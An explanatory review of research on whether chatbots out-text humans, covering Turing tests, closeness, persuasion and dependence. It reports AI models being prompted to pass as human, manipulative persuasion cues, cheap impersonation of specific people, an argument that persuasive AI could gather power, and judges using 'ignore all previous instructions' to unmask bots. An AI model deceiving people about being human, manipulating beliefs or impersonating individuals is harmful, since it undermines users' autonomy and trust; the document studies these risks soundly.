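# Can conversational AI text better than people, and how persuasive does that make it?

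## What it would mean for AI to text better than people

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in writing. People use chatbots to find facts and get work done, and many now also turn to them for the company, comfort and advice they once got by text message only from other people. When someone is texting, does an AI do better at the other end of the conversation than another person would?

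An AI could text better than people in at least four senses. It might pass for human more convincingly than a real person does. It might leave people feeling closer to it or liking it more. It might change more minds or get more people to act. Or people might come back to it more often. Researchers mostly study these outcomes separately, and a chatbot that does well on one can do badly on another.

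### Four outcomes

The usual check on whether a machine passes for human is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then picks the one that seems human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with five-minute chats on a split screen styled like a messaging app. The score is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. At 50% the judges do no better than chance, and a score reliably above that means the machine seemed more human than the person did. Passing depends largely on manner, since judges explaining their choices cited style and the flow of the chat (a typo, a dodged question) much more often than knowledge or reasoning.

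Researchers measure closeness by asking people how close they feel. Replika is a companion app, in which a chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner over a long period. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika users in one study rated their AI companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The products differ, and presumably so do their users, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

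Researchers usually measure whether someone's mind has changed by how far their answer moves on a rating scale. They measure changes in behavior by counting actions, such as giving part of a small cash bonus to charity. To measure whether people return, they check usage records or ask whom people would rather talk to next time.

In some experiments, one of these outcomes improves while another gets worse. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an AI write as briefly and as slowly as a human persuader. Its partners rated it as more humanlike, but it changed their minds less.

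Talking to a chatbot may also make people more willing to talk to one again, even if they did not find it better than a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, and told them which it was. Only the people who had asked for an AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first.

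### Language models and the medium of text

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes replies word by word and is trained on text that often runs to hundreds of billions of words. Some of that text consists of people trying to persuade each other, so a model may pick up their techniques without anyone intending it, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*.

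Post-training, the training that follows that first stage, shapes how the model behaves. Developers can use it to make a model more helpful or to reward replies that change readers' minds.

A persona prompt is a set of written instructions telling a model to write as a particular kind of person, and it involves no training. For their Turing test, Jones and Bergen described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, as the human in 73% of games when it had that prompt, and in 36% when it didn't. Results for GPT-4.5 therefore depend on its instructions as well as the model itself.

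Text suits conversational AI. According to Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in communication* (1991), people who write to each other can't see or hear each other, but they can reread what was said and often revise a message before sending it. A pause that would be awkward face to face goes unnoticed in a letter, and live chat falls somewhere in between. Typing also takes more effort than speaking, so people use fewer words to get something done. Messages between strangers on a dating app averaged about 11 words, according to *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016).

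Communicating without a face or voice doesn't put a language model at a disadvantage, and it can write longer messages with almost no extra effort. In experiments, the human partners are also usually strangers, so they can't draw on a shared past.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In most AI research, persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) notes that some authors reserve the word for giving reasons. In that narrower sense, a chatbot that wins people over with made-up facts has not persuaded them. The broad sense is more useful for experiments, because a person or model told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix honest and dishonest methods.

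Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. El-Sayed and colleagues use the example of a fitness coach, who persuades a client with reasons when he explains the proven health benefits of exercise, but manipulates the client when he makes him ashamed of his body. A coach may well do both in one session, so the two are harder to tell apart in a transcript than in theory.

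Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation. One influential view defines manipulation as hidden influence, but people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are fairly obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses this objection. Jones and Bergen raise another hard case in their review of persuasion research, that of a speaker who uses only true facts but picks the ones that suit their purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the distinction as contentious in practice.

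How far a model shifts someone's opinion does not show whether it tried to manipulate them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) counted how often a model used manipulative cues and separately measured whether the people it talked to changed their beliefs or behaviour. More frequent cues did not consistently go with more change. The team counts even a failed attempt at manipulation as a harm, because it is meant to get around the other person's reasoning.

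### Heavy use and dependence

Dependence on a chatbot is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other parts of life, so coming back to one is not in itself a bad sign. A translator can use a chatbot heavily all day and close it at six without being dependent. A person looks dependent if she means to chat for ten minutes before bed, is still typing at two in the morning, and does the same the next night although her work is suffering, even if she spends fewer hours on it than the translator.

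Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) make much the same distinction in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They call use problematic when it is hard to regulate and interferes with the rest of life, whereas heavy use may be purposeful and controlled.

Measuring dependence on chatbots is messier because researchers adapt the questionnaires for their own studies. Many of these questionnaires come from research on substance abuse and internet addiction, with items on preoccupation, loss of control and lost sleep. Suh and colleagues dropped two of the eleven items on an existing ChatGPT scale, added one of their own and changed the scoring, so their scores can't be compared with any published cutoff.

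The scales may also miss what users mean by "dependence". Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who said they felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing measures. Participants described dependence in terms of constant use, saving effort, handing tasks over and their own abilities fading. Questions about craving and withdrawal are not designed to measure that. Two studies can therefore report very different rates of "dependence" just because they used different questions.

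### How a persuasion experiment measures its effect

Much of the evidence on changing minds comes from one basic design, which the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues illustrate. Participants first rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. After the chat, they rated the same stance again.

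Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which partner. With enough people, the groups start out much alike in politics, age and stubbornness, so a clear difference at the end most likely comes from the conversation. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different numbers, so the control group has a neutral chat to show how much answers change when nobody is trying to persuade them.

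Researchers also preregister such studies by putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record before collecting data. This makes it much harder to try twenty analyses and publish only the one with the most favorable result.

The arithmetic is simple. The numbers here are invented. Suppose two groups both start with an average agreement of 40. One group has a persuasive chat and ends at 52. The other has a neutral chat and ends at 41. The effect is

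52 − 41 = 11 percentage points.

The AI's effect is 11 points rather than the full 12-point rise from 40 to 52, because agreement in the neutral group rose by a point without any persuasion. If another group talks to a human persuader and ends at 47 (also an invented figure), the human's effect is 6 points and the AI's advantage over the human is 5. Either "11 points" or "5 points" could appear in a headline about the same AI, but the first compares it with no persuasion and the second with a human persuader.

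The average change in agreement doesn't measure how many people switched sides or would vote differently. An average can rise by 11 points because everyone moved 11 points, or because one person in five moved 55 points and the rest didn't move. Someone who goes from 20 to 31 still opposes the policy. Hackenburg and colleagues separately report the share of opponents who became supporters, but even those people only changed a rating and may not vote differently.

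The timing of the rating also matters, because one taken straight after the chat may capture a passing impression. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again five to ten months later, and 2,782 did. Most of the AI's effect had gone, but some remained. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. However, return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, which makes the comparison between the two groups more reliable.

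Effects from different studies can't always be ranked together, because the studies may use different controls. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side instead of having a conversation. Their effect is therefore the difference between chatting with the model and reading one-sided material. Small talk is a much easier baseline to beat.

### Which humans?

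Any claim that AI beats people depends on which people took part. The humans in Jones and Bergen's Turing test were undergraduates and paid online participants. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the human listener was another study participant who had been told to be supportive and empathetic. If an AI does better than these participants, it does better than a willing stranger with five minutes to talk, but that isn't direct evidence of how it compares with a close friend or a counsellor.

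Hackenburg and colleagues went furthest in varying the standard. Their human persuaders included:

- 132 ordinary online workers, with no preparation.
- 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people.
- 56 elite debaters, each with a semifinal place or better at a big international tournament. They researched the issues in advance, and 43 of them came back for another round after coaching.
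- Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, 19 of them in the experiment on attitudes.

Comparing AI with each group tests a different claim. Beating the online workers shows that an AI outdoes a random stranger with little practice and little at stake. Comparing it with the tournament winners addresses the objection that most people are bad at persuasion. Debaters are very good with facts, but they train to win debates, which may not be the same skill as persuading one sceptical person by chat. The comparison with canvassers is the most relevant to whether a charity or campaign could replace its paid persuaders with software.

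The persuaders in all of these groups were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, while much real texting is between people who know each other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the recipient already knows and trusts.

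## Why fluent conversation might persuade, and why it might not

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would outdo humans at persuasion long before it outdid them at general intelligence. He added that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He gave no reasons in his one-sentence post. Psychologists and AI researchers have offered many, some of them decades before chatbots worked well, but there are also serious reasons to think he is wrong.

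### Treating a computer as a person

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford University ran experiments in which people applied ordinary social rules to computers. They called the idea Computers Are Social Actors. In the best-known experiment, a computer tutored students and then praised its own teaching. Students rated it more highly when they gave their ratings on that same computer than when they used an identical one in the next room, apparently out of politeness. Reeves and Nass argued that people respond to social cues automatically, even from a machine, because humans evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially.

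The same habit may make people easier to influence. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then swapped comments with a computer whose ranking was generated from the student's own by a fixed rule, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Half the students were told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation. They moved closer to the computer's ranking than the others did and thought its information was better, though the text was identical for everyone. Just putting a student on the "blue team" with a "blue computer" made no difference. A chatbot helping someone with a job application is in a similar position to the computer with the shared evaluation, since the user does well only if the chatbot does.

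The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people; the original had 10 in each group. In the original, students rated the computer 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. In the repeat, both scores were 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new.

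That counts against the claim that the response is automatic and permanent. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the desktop computer never called itself "I" and showed no emotion. According to *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), an AI does not have to seem human to engage people socially, and language models supply far more social cues than older machines did. The original experiments also involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, so they can't show what happens when a machine remembers earlier conversations.

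### Closeness through self-disclosure

Self-disclosure means telling a partner personal things about one's life and feelings. The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in their 1973 social penetration theory that it is the main thing that turns strangers into friends. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes how it can grow in breadth, which covers the range of topics and the time and detail people give to each, and in depth, which is how intimate the information feels. Two colleagues who chat daily about football, films and the office printer have breadth without much depth.

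People feel closer after sharing something personal, and then share more. Psychologists have used this to speed up friendship in the laboratory by having pairs of strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. But *MATE* (2025) stresses that the outcome depends on whether a response matches the depth of what the other person disclosed. For example, "that sounds tough!" is too light a response to news of a death.

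People may confide in a chatbot that appears to confide in them, even though it has no personal experiences to share. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites an experiment from 2000 in which people told a computer more about themselves after it "disclosed" something first. Later chatbot studies found the same, although the benefit depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and appropriate. Users also tell chatbots sensitive things they would not tell another person, according to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025).

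If closeness works this way, a five-minute experiment captures only the start of it. *Risks from AI persuasion* is an essay from the days of GPT-3. Its author guesses that friends and partners affect people's views far more than any campaign does, and that most persuasion is limited by a shortage of personal interaction time. Companion apps remove that shortage. The essay compares their influence to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse, which requires no superhuman skill.

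Novelty could have the opposite effect. Heyselaar describes a three-week study in which people rated a chatbot "friend" lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation.

### What the reader fills in

The communication researcher Joseph Walther argued in 1996 that text can make people feel closer than they would face to face because it leaves out a lot. He called such communication hyperpersonal. Writers choose which side of themselves to show, and readers fill in the gaps, often generously. Each person then starts living up to the other's flattering picture of them, which makes the picture more convincing.

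Walther was writing about people, but his account of the writer also fits a language model very well. A language model shows no boredom unless instructed to, and a persona prompt can specify how it presents itself. His account of the reader is less certain to apply, because a person who imagines someone kind and funny at the other end may stop doing so once a label identifies the partner as an AI.

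In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) list the lack of a body as a disadvantage for AI persuasion, because people use body language and speech patterns to decide whom to trust. A chatbot also lacks first-hand experience, so it can't have eaten at the restaurant it recommends. In a text chat, neither partner's body is visible, so only the lack of first-hand experience remains a disadvantage.

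### Stamina, cost and practice

Burtell and Woodside also list practical advantages. An AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It doesn't tire or lose patience with difficult people. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them only every few months, whereas an AI could check in as often as is useful and adjust its approach based on what happened with all its other patients. Language models can also draw on information about almost every subject, so they can answer the objection a person raises instead of reciting a script.

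Practice could matter most in the long run. *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay also written when GPT-3 was new, argues that many techniques are too fiddly for humans because nobody has enough conversations to learn which version works on a particular kind of person. A system that has millions of conversations might learn this. The essay's author still expects progress to be gradual and defenses to improve too.

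*Risks from AI persuasion* estimates the cost of collecting data to train a persuasive model. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for 5 million hours of people chatting with a model and then reporting their opinions, or 30 million examples at ten minutes a chat. The essay also gives the main objection, which is that opinions reported straight after a chat may be insincere or short-lived, so a model trained on them could become excellent at producing agreement that doesn't last.

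An AI's stamina hardly matters in a ten-minute experiment but might matter a great deal over six months. Low cost doesn't make a conversation more persuasive, but an AI that was only as persuasive as a paid canvasser would still be worth using if it cost a hundredth as much.

### People are not that gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than is often claimed. They compare a message with what they already believe, look at the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier thinks most propaganda and advertising fails because of these checks, which researchers call epistemic vigilance. Evolution also gives a reason to expect such vigilance, since ancestors whom any stranger could talk into anything would have done badly.

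By October 2025, Altman was worried that a single model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. In that month's Conversations with Tyler episode, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

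Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, doubts that vigilance will work as well against chatbots as against people. People look for reasons to doubt, and if they find none they tend to accept what they hear. When a human gives a fluent and patient answer to a specific question, it usually reflects knowledge and effort. A language model can produce such an answer easily, whether or not the content is true. It also has no visible financial motive, so it doesn't arouse the suspicion people feel towards a salesman. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis, and allows that people could learn to discount fluent AI text as they learned to discount advertising.

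Maynard also draws on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research which holds that people who recognize an attempt to persuade them start questioning the speaker's motives and tactics. Someone asking a chatbot for help may not notice such an attempt. Telling them that it is an AI might not help much, since they still wouldn't know its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) therefore distinguishes between notifying users that they are talking to an AI and notifying them that someone has set it up to persuade.

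Vigilance allows people to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Mercier's account is therefore consistent with a chatbot changing people's views substantially by giving them accurate, relevant evidence, but a chatbot that did so with bad arguments for unwelcome conclusions would count against it.

### Small effects in politics, and the shortage of attention

The doubters' best numbers come from experiments on political advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or, as a control, a car insurance ad. On average, the campaign ads moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7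 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The researchers checked whether the small average effect hid large effects on a few people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) cite an earlier review by Kalla and Broockman, which similarly found that several kinds of campaigning had close to zero effect on people's final choices in general elections.

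These results are a reasonable starting point, but they don't settle how persuasive a chatbot can be because, unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer questions. Most Americans had also heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by the autumn of 2016, so their views of the candidates were probably harder to shift than their views on an obscure planning rule would be.

A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it, so even a very persuasive one may have less total effect than an ad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ad moves ten million viewers by one point each, while a chatbot moves 100,000 users by ten points each. The ad has produced ten times as much total change. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe how the small effects of television ads can add up to enough to matter in a close election. They also found that it is hard to tell in advance which ads will persuade, and that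 testing mainly helps campaigns that can afford to show the winning ads widely. Evidence on how many people political chatbots reach outside experiments comes later.

### When arguments count and when their number does

Whether a good argument persuades people more than a long list of mediocre ones may depend on how hard they are thinking. This is the central idea of the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" here means thinking a message through. People with the motivation and ability to do that respond to the quality of the arguments, while others rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems expert or how many arguments there are.

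In one experiment, Petty and Cacioppo had students read a proposal to make undergraduates pass a new exam before graduating. They told some students that the exam might start the next year, and others that it was ten years away. The proposal came with either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Students who would never take the exam agreed more when there were nine arguments, even weak ones. Students who might have to take it agreed more after reading nine strong arguments than three, but less after reading nine weak arguments than three.

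A language model can produce nine arguments in a few seconds, and later experiments test the effect of claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. If the claims are good, more of them should help persuade both people who think carefully and people who don't. Weak claims are a better test of whether people are thinking carefully, because they should put off only those who are. Having to type replies may make people think more carefully, which ads rarely do.

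Researchers can make the model fit almost any result by deciding afterward that the participants must have been thinking carefully, or must not have been. The model makes a testable prediction only when researchers first measure or vary how much people care.

### Offering people something they want

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks that most persuasion means finding something that benefits both sides and showing the other person why it is good for them, which is simpler than the contest over beliefs described above. His example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated the Senate's 203 committee seats as possible trades, learned what each senator wanted, and arranged swaps that left them better off and in his debt. This worked even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

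An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could arrange many more such deals. Binder concludes that honest persuasion alone sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, and that this bound is probably well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system. Honest persuasion could still be dangerous, because each person might gain from their own deal while the AI, or its owner, gathered more power than any of them would have chosen. Competing AIs might offer people better terms, unless one with a small lead used its gains to pull further ahead.

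Johnson could offer people real favors, while a chatbot in a typical persuasion experiment argues for one opinion and has nothing to trade. A modest effect in such an experiment would therefore be weak evidence about Binder's argument, and a large effect wouldn't confirm it either.

### Predictions

- If people respond socially to machines automatically, telling them that their partner is an AI should barely reduce its influence. If Walther's model applies, the label should make people feel much less close to it.
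- A notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade should weaken it more than a notice that it is an AI.
- Over several weeks, closeness should grow as people disclose more. If novelty explains the early appeal, it should fade instead.
- A model trained on the results of earlier conversations should persuade better than the same model without that training. Its lead over humans should widen in long or repeated conversations, when people tire.
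- If vigilance works against chatbots, they should have little success with bad arguments for conclusions people dislike.
- Extra weak claims should win over people who don't much care about an issue and put off those who do.
- Outside experiments, the number of people willing to talk to a persuasive chatbot should limit its total effect more than its skill does.
- AI should have its largest advantage where it can find something the listener actually wants, and knowing its purpose should matter least there.

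## Experiments on whether AI passes as human and builds closeness

### The three-party Turing test

In the simplest Turing test, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. A judge who assumes that most partners are people will mistake many machines for humans. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the stricter three-party test, in which the judge knows that exactly one of two partners is human. When other researchers ran this test with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

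Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person trying to prove they were human. A typical round lasted about four minutes and eight messages. The machines' replies arrived after a delay that depended on the length of the messages, so judges couldn't identify them by speed alone.

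The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, follows hand-written rules and is not a language model.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
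| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat real people in both groups. LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, beat the online participants but only tied with the undergraduates. A tie counts as a pass, which is slightly awkward because judges who guessed at random would also produce one. The experiment included ELIZA to check for random guessing. Judges told it apart from a person far more often than chance, so most of them were paying attention.

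Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, even though its instructions explained that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. Jones and Bergen's preprint says the persona prompt described a 19-year-old character and asked for no full stops and mostly messages of under five words. They chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. Short messages seem to help an AI pass as human, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that slower, shorter replies made their AI less persuasive.

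In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can act human but are worse at working out what that requires. A newer experiment in Finland suggests otherwise. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 about their planned Turing test and asked it to write the persona prompt. It described a young Finnish adult who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. It also warned against lists and "continual friendly validation". The researchers used this prompt almost unchanged, and the model passed.

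### Judging by the wrong cues

Judges in the American experiment mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a trick such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Judges who used chatbots often or knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others.

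A machine can seem more human than a real person because a judge can only compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. A persona that avoids everything people associate with AI can likewise be judged human over a real person who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen wonder whether their human participants would have done equally well if someone had told them to act like a slangy 19-year-old too.

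The 73% is therefore partly a measure of what people in 2025 believed about AI, and it could fall as those beliefs catch up.

In a Finnish study, outdated beliefs about AI misled judges. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, since its training text contains much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In each of 36 games, a judge sent questions to a person and to ChatGPT and compared the answers. One judge asked what the two would tell their ten-year-old selves. The first answer casually advised not worrying so much about what others think, and the second recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge wrongly decided that the first was human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb, which the researchers present as an example of how style misleads.

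Judges cited colloquial language in 23 assessments, always as evidence of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the rest. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games of this kind, where people pretended to belong to a group they weren't part of. Language models don't struggle with local slang the way human outsiders do.

At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the experiment can't rule out some ability to spot the AI, and it would probably miss it if Finnish judges could pick out the human 60% of the time. The software also gave ChatGPT the length of the person's answer to match, which removed a clue that a judge would normally have.

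### More time, more people, and a voice

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 online participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, a lead over real people that barely reached statistical significance. They picked LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of games and ELIZA in 17%.

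GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but the model and the time limit both changed, so either could be the reason. LLaMa-3.1 is the only language model tested in both versions. Its score among online participants fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. More time may help some judges, but tripling it didn't make people reliable at identifying the machine.

AI has been easier to detect in group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked each participant which of the others were human. People were 72% accurate. The AIs wrote messages more than three times as long as the human average of 5.3 words, sent about three and a half times as many, and made half as many spelling mistakes. These were small models that anyone can download, so a stronger model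 with a good persona prompt might well do better. For comparison, Di Maio and colleagues cite *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with one partner. Players who met a bot recognized it only 60% of the time.

People also have trouble telling AI from humans when they only read a conversation. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people real Reddit discussions next to AI-written ones on the same topics. Readers mistook the AI version for the real one 39% of the time. Llama 3 fooled them more often than GPT-4o, although the researchers had told both models only to behave like Reddit users.

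The readers who did best mentioned tone and formality most often. Several complained that the AI comments were too long, though the models had instructions to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the AI comments contained less information for their length, which would be hard to fix with a word limit.

People seem to recognize machines more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. The design differs too much from Jones and Bergen's for a direct comparison, but the result fits the idea that text hides much of what would identify a machine.

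### Imitating one person's texting

Imitating a specific 19-year-old is harder than imitating a generic one, especially when texting their friends. For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 individuals. Each participant texted for three minutes with either that individual or an AI imitating them. The best AI was a small Llama model with extra training on the person's messages and a searchable record of their past conversations. It passed as the person in 44% of chats. The real people passed in 71%, so participants mistook someone they knew for an AI more than a quarter of the time.

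Larger models that were only prompted did worse, even with a sample of the person's chats to copy and the same kind of record to search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats and GPT-4o in 5%. They were too polished and far too enthusiastic. The models with extra training got the tone right more often but sometimes changed the subject for no reason. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5, so impersonating someone whose messages have leaked is cheap.

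Knowing a person helps in spotting an imitation of them. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on ten years of one volunteer's messages and asked people to rank the models' replies alongside the volunteer's own. Friends ranked the real replies highest, while strangers, who had only a short profile to go on, preferred some of the imitations. The study had only seven friends and five strangers, and they ranked single replies, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions.

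In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) brought back the three-party format and added human impostors. They first tested groups of three friends. One friend texted with the other two, one of whom was impersonating the other, and tried to tell them apart. They chatted about set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask personal questions that would give away the answer. The friend who was guessing got it right in 17 of 30 rounds, just over half.

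The team then built an AI version of the lead author, Muhammad Rizky Wellyanto, from an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The AI won 7 of 10 rounds against friends who were also imitating him, and 7 of 20 against Wellyanto himself. Both results could be due to chance, so the experiment can't show that the AI imitates him better than his friends do. It does suggest that people may find it harder than they expect to recognize a friend from texts about elephants.

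Software can pick up differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 got 78% right and GPT-5.5 got 76%. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trained a program to tell AI-written social media replies from human ones. According to Bouleimen and colleagues, the remaining differences were mostly in emotion and style, and they shrank when the models received further training or examples of the style to copy.

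Casual writing appears to be the hardest kind to copy. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five samples of an ordinary person's writing and tested whether authorship software would attribute their imitations to that person. When GPT-4o imitated news articles, the software's top five guesses included the imitated writer 87% of the time, compared with 60% for emails and 27% for Reddit posts. Some of that gap may exist because the writers in some collections are easier to tell apart. Still, a model can sound like a casual texter long before it can imitate a particular person, and a stranger can only judge the general style.

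### Becoming fast friends with a fictional student

None of these experiments measured whether people liked the partner they were trying to identify. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied closeness in 492 university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. The students did a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a laboratory method for speeding up friendship.

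Each student first waited through a fake search for a partner. They then answered eight questions, reading the partner's answer after giving their own to each one. Students were randomly assigned to either small talk or "deep talk", which covered things like their most treasured memory and what they value most in a friend.

In fact, there was no live partner. Students had written the human answers earlier in a laboratory, believing that someone else in the room would read them. Kleinert and colleagues randomly chose the answers of three men and three women. They generated the AI answers in February 2024 with Google's PaLM 2, using a one-sentence prompt that asked it to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer as each of them. The researchers gave the human partners the invented students' names, ages, home towns and subjects, so only the answers to the eight questions differed.

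Afterwards, the students showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing from nine drawings of two circles, ranging from barely related to heavily overlapping. The first study included 322 students, who all believed that their partner was human. In deep talk, the AI's answers scored 4.48 and the human answers 3.85. In small talk, the human answers scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that gap could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of talk, the scores were almost the same. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted before the study that the human answers would score higher, with the largest gap in deep talk.

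The Fast Friends Procedure is supposed to bring people closer through personal questions, yet the human answers scored, if anything, lower in deep talk than in small talk. Perhaps the six people whose answers were randomly chosen were a bit guarded. With so few people, the AI's win may be partly due to who was chosen.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI won because its answers revealed more. They measured self-disclosure with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38 and the human ones 32. Students also felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and disclosed slightly more in return.

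This explanation is plausible and fits social penetration theory, but the evidence for it is only correlational. A partner's self-disclosure accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness. The AI's answers may also have been warmer or better written, and the study can't separate the effects of those qualities from the effect of disclosure. The students' own disclosure did not predict how close they felt, which doesn't fit the theory well. A better test would have the same AI reveal a lot to some people and little to others.

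The invented students had an advantage over real ones because a language model can tell a stranger about a painful memory without the risk of an unkind reply or gossip that a person would face. It can also make up whatever memory suits the question.

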